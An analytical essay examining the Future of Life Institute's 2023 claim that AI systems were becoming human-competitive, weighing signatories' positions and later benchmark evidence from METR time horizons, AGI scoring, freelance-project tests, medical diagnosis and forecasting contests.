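FLI also treated AGI as a further step, describing it as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". It assumed that such systems were possible and would come sooner than many expected, but admitted that it might be wrong. So anyone who answered the claim by denying that GPT-4 was close to AGI was disputing something FLI hadn't asserted. But FLI had encouraged this confusion by citing a paper with AGI in its title.

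FLI also restated the claim in its newsletter on the same day as the FAQs. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, wrote that the largest models are "increasingly capable of surpassing human performance across many domains". This is a stronger claim than that they compete with humans, and FLI still didn't specify which people or which domains. The FAQ wording is probably the best guide to what FLI meant, but it would be too charitable to assume FLI had that definition in mind all along.

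Tegmark and Bengio defended the premise by pointing to language. In September 2023, Tegmark said in Semafor's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that progress had been much faster than many had expected. He said that three years earlier, most experts had thought AI was decades away from mastering language and common knowledge well enough to fool a human. Tegmark also relied on the Sparks paper in an essay for TIME, though Futurism wrote that the paper "reads more like marketing material".

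Bengio came to the same view after initial doubts. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found enough incoherent answers to think it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, he had come to think that the best systems had mostly mastered language and could essentially pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. That was a remarkable achievement, but it differs from the competence at general tasks that FLI described, because a program can sound exactly like a lawyer and still give bad legal advice.

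Russell's position was only partly consistent with a broad reading of the letter's claim. According to *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023), from CHAI, the research centre he leads, Russell argued in the Guardian on 2 April that companies had let loose systems with abilities exceeding human capacity. But Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023) quotes him describing GPT-4 as "limited in its ability to form and execute complex plans". This is a large exception, because long, open-ended work depends on planning.

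### Does the pause need the claim?

Marcus dismissed the Sparks paper but signed the letter. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he agreed that the letter was "hypey" and repeated that language models were unreliable and not close to AGI. He signed because companies were deploying them very widely, with little regulation, and he thought this could tear society apart. On this view, the models' unreliability is part of the danger. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that he did not sign a later one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he still expected AGI to come from something other than language models.

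He was not alone. For an MIT course paper, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, and received 37 contributions. Most of these signatories did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. They signed mainly to make developers, regulators and the public pay attention. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows that some people supported the letter without believing all its premises.

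Marcus's argument for a pause doesn't rely on the claim, but the harms he described come from systems already in use. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, the proposed pause would have left those systems on the market. Rules about deployment would have addressed his concerns better.

A pause in training makes more sense as a precaution against the next systems. That argument assumes that the next models might be dangerously more capable and that nobody can tell in advance, but it doesn't require GPT-4 to match people at anything in particular. Bengio made roughly this argument in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier, and that an unexpected acceleration had changed his mind. He also wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 will become autonomous. In the FAQs, FLI fell back on a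 similar argument for people who still thought AGI was hype, saying that AI systems are growing more powerful and "we don't know their upper bound".

A system also doesn't have to be general to be dangerous. FLI's example was a drug-design model that could not do most human work, but that researchers had used in 2022 to design chemical weapons. According to the newsletter, it produced more than 40,000 candidates in about six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

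The claim makes the call for a pause more urgent. If GPT-4 had been far below people at every task, it would have been harder to argue that laboratories should stop at once. But one can accept the claim and still reject the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor thought containment was hopeless whatever the models could do, because the knowledge needed to build them was already widespread and a model of roughly GPT-3's class could run on a 2020 MacBook Air.

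## How AI systems have compared with people since 2023

Testing whether AI systems were "becoming" human-competitive requires applying the same measure to systems released at different times. Few measures cover systems as old as GPT-4. The most widely discussed of these comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and is based on how long a task takes a person.

### Longer and longer tasks

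METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. Their average time measures how hard each task is. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act over many steps, then tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. It can be written as

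p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t the time the task takes a human expert, β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h the agent's "time horizon". When t equals h, p is one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. If β is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

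METR uses human completion times only to measure the length of tasks. It averages only the successful attempts, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent is as reliable as an expert at four-hour tasks.

| Model | Year | Time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | ~30 seconds | Clark |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | METR |
| o1 | 2024 | ~40 minutes | Clark |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | METR |
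| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | ~12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | late 2026 | about a work week | Faisal |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR (2026), which estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists the earlier models. The last row comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which took it from The Information's account of METR's November update. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown almost 700-fold since GPT-4, or between nine and ten doublings.

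The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Early in 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the human times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

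Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that easier range, so the first tenfold gain after it was less impressive than it looks. The later gains, from half an hour to a week, were harder.

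METR's tasks are mostly about software, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates in other fields, but from very different starting points. It compares a model with a two-hour horizon to a new hire or freelancer with two hours to spend, rather than to someone who knows the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

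*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure for METR. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before.

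OpenAI has found the same gap internally, where its models do less well on tasks set by employees than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to quantify this gap. Horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores, at 80% reliability instead of 50%, were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work. That ratio is very rough because it compares an extrapolation with a measurement on different tasks. But even a much smaller gap would matter for the broad reading, which is about the work people are actually given.

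### An educated adult's range of abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured breadth instead of length. Tegmark, Bengio and Marcus are co-authors, although Marcus had dismissed the Sparks paper that Tegmark relied on. The group defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Their list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system that solves all the tasks scores 100.

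GPT-4 scored 27. It got 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge and 6 for reading and writing, but none for on-the-spot reasoning, vision, hearing or storing new long-term memories. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning, but still none for storing new long-term memories.

This is good evidence of a trend. It also explains how GPT-4 could do so well in exams, since exams reward knowledge and fluent writing, and GPT-4 was strong in both.

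The total is harder to interpret. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain new information could be called generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give both models zero. That seems too harsh, because it would hide all the progress between them. The ten separate scores are more informative than either average.

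These scores stop at GPT-5, but later results bear on two of the gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a player can work out unfamiliar environments. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this effectively human parity. As for memory, Astra can keep notes during long programming sessions and search its earlier work. Reynolds regards such aids as a way to "fake persistence". An employer might not care, since people keep notes too, but people also get better at a job with experience.

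Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score measures cognitive abilities and doesn't directly predict automation. For that one needs work products.

### Pieces of work and whole projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks drawn from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. Professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. *GDPval* reports that the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality" and that scores had risen roughly linearly over time.

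In the same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI agents failed almost all of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on platforms such as Upwork, including game development, 3D modelling, video production and data analysis. According to Austin County News Online, the projects represented more than 6,000 hours of work worth $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Judges compared each AI result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 0.8% (Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By mid-2026 the best result was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

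Both results can be right. A report with a small flaw can still beat an expert's report in a side-by-side comparison, but a video game that crashes on the second level is unacceptable to a client even if most of it works. Suppose a project has ten parts, and an AI system does each part acceptably 70% of the time. If the failures are independent, it delivers an acceptable project only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Evaluators would rate the system nearly as good as a professional if they graded the parts separately, but very poor if they graded whole projects.

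The fields differ too, since many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, video or playable games, which the worker has to look at and try out. The human standard is also stricter than it seems, because the freelancers' results are finished jobs, so the AI is compared with people who succeeded, not with everyone who might have taken the job and done it badly.

Newer tests suggest that this difference between parts of a job and whole jobs extends beyond freelance work. The Decoder reported on a test of 91 office tasks that required information from several sources. Claude Fable 5 did best but fully solved only 3% of them. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining sources. A manager might not notice such an error until it had caused damage.

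The most recent test is also the closest to an ordinary workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that no model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The two models in the title were the strongest available. However, Epoch's work is research, which is probably harder to delegate than most office work.

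### Doctors and forecasters

AI has outperformed some highly trained people on well-defined tasks. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85% of a set of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the success rate of experienced physicians.

According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the set had 304 interactive cases, and the human group was 21 American and British doctors. The Stack also wondered whether the system could identify rare diseases but not common ones. The worry is fair because medical journals seldom publish ordinary cases, so a high score on published cases is weak evidence about routine diagnosis.

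A doctor who met one of these cases at work could call a specialist, so the physicians' score probably understates what a hospital can do. A simulated patient also doesn't forget symptoms or leave before the test results arrive. Still, this comparison is better evidence for the narrow reading than GPT-4's bar exam percentile, because Microsoft tested doctors itself instead of estimating how other people had scored.

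Forecasting provides an even tougher human group. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie:

| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
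| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero, since a gap at least this large would occur about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. That doesn't prove they are equal, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so only the better bots keep up with the professionals.

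This series also shows that past results can be a poor guide to whether AI systems are "becoming" human-competitive. In mid-2025 the results suggested that the bots were falling further behind, but within a year they had nearly caught up.

Other forecasting results support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with an elite human group on a different set of questions. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he changed his mind when AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. He works with a company that makes such agents, but the leaderboard is public.

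### Open-ended research

Research is a harder test of the broad reading, because the researcher has to decide what is worth trying. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases its conclusion on two case studies. Agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results. Two papers are a very small sample, and an author may harshly judge an answer that differs from their own.

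AI has made discoveries in mathematics. In 2023 GPT-4 did no better than guessing on a school mathematics contest. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the best human result of 240. Newsroom America's report offers an explanation for why AI has done better at mathematics than at choosing research directions. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

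### The two readings in 2023 and 2026

In March 2023, the narrow reading was roughly true of GPT-4, with the exceptions shown by its exam results. The broad reading was false because GPT-4 couldn't match people across most of their work. It failed half the time at software tasks that take people three or four minutes, and it scored zero on tests of on-the-spot reasoning.

By late 2026 the narrow reading is true by a wide margin, and AI systems are being compared with people who are much harder to match than exam candidates. The broad reading is probably still false. Models succeed at week-long software tasks about half the time, but they fail at most whole freelance projects and fall short of Epoch's standard for its staff. This could change quickly. The freelance figures date from mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and the forecasting bots show how fast a large gap can close.

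The trend that FLI described was real and it continued, but this doesn't make the evidence in footnote 3 any better. If AI progress had stopped in April 2023, GPT-4's exam scores and the Sparks paper's unicorn would have been the same, but the claim would now look like a false alarm. How well those sources supported the claim depends on what a careful reader could have inferred from them at the time, and they contained uneven gains from one model to the next and a collection of striking examples. By METR's figures, the time horizon grew about sevenfold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would have been much better evidence that AI systems were "becoming" human-competitive, but METR didn't publish its method until March 2025, two years after the letter.
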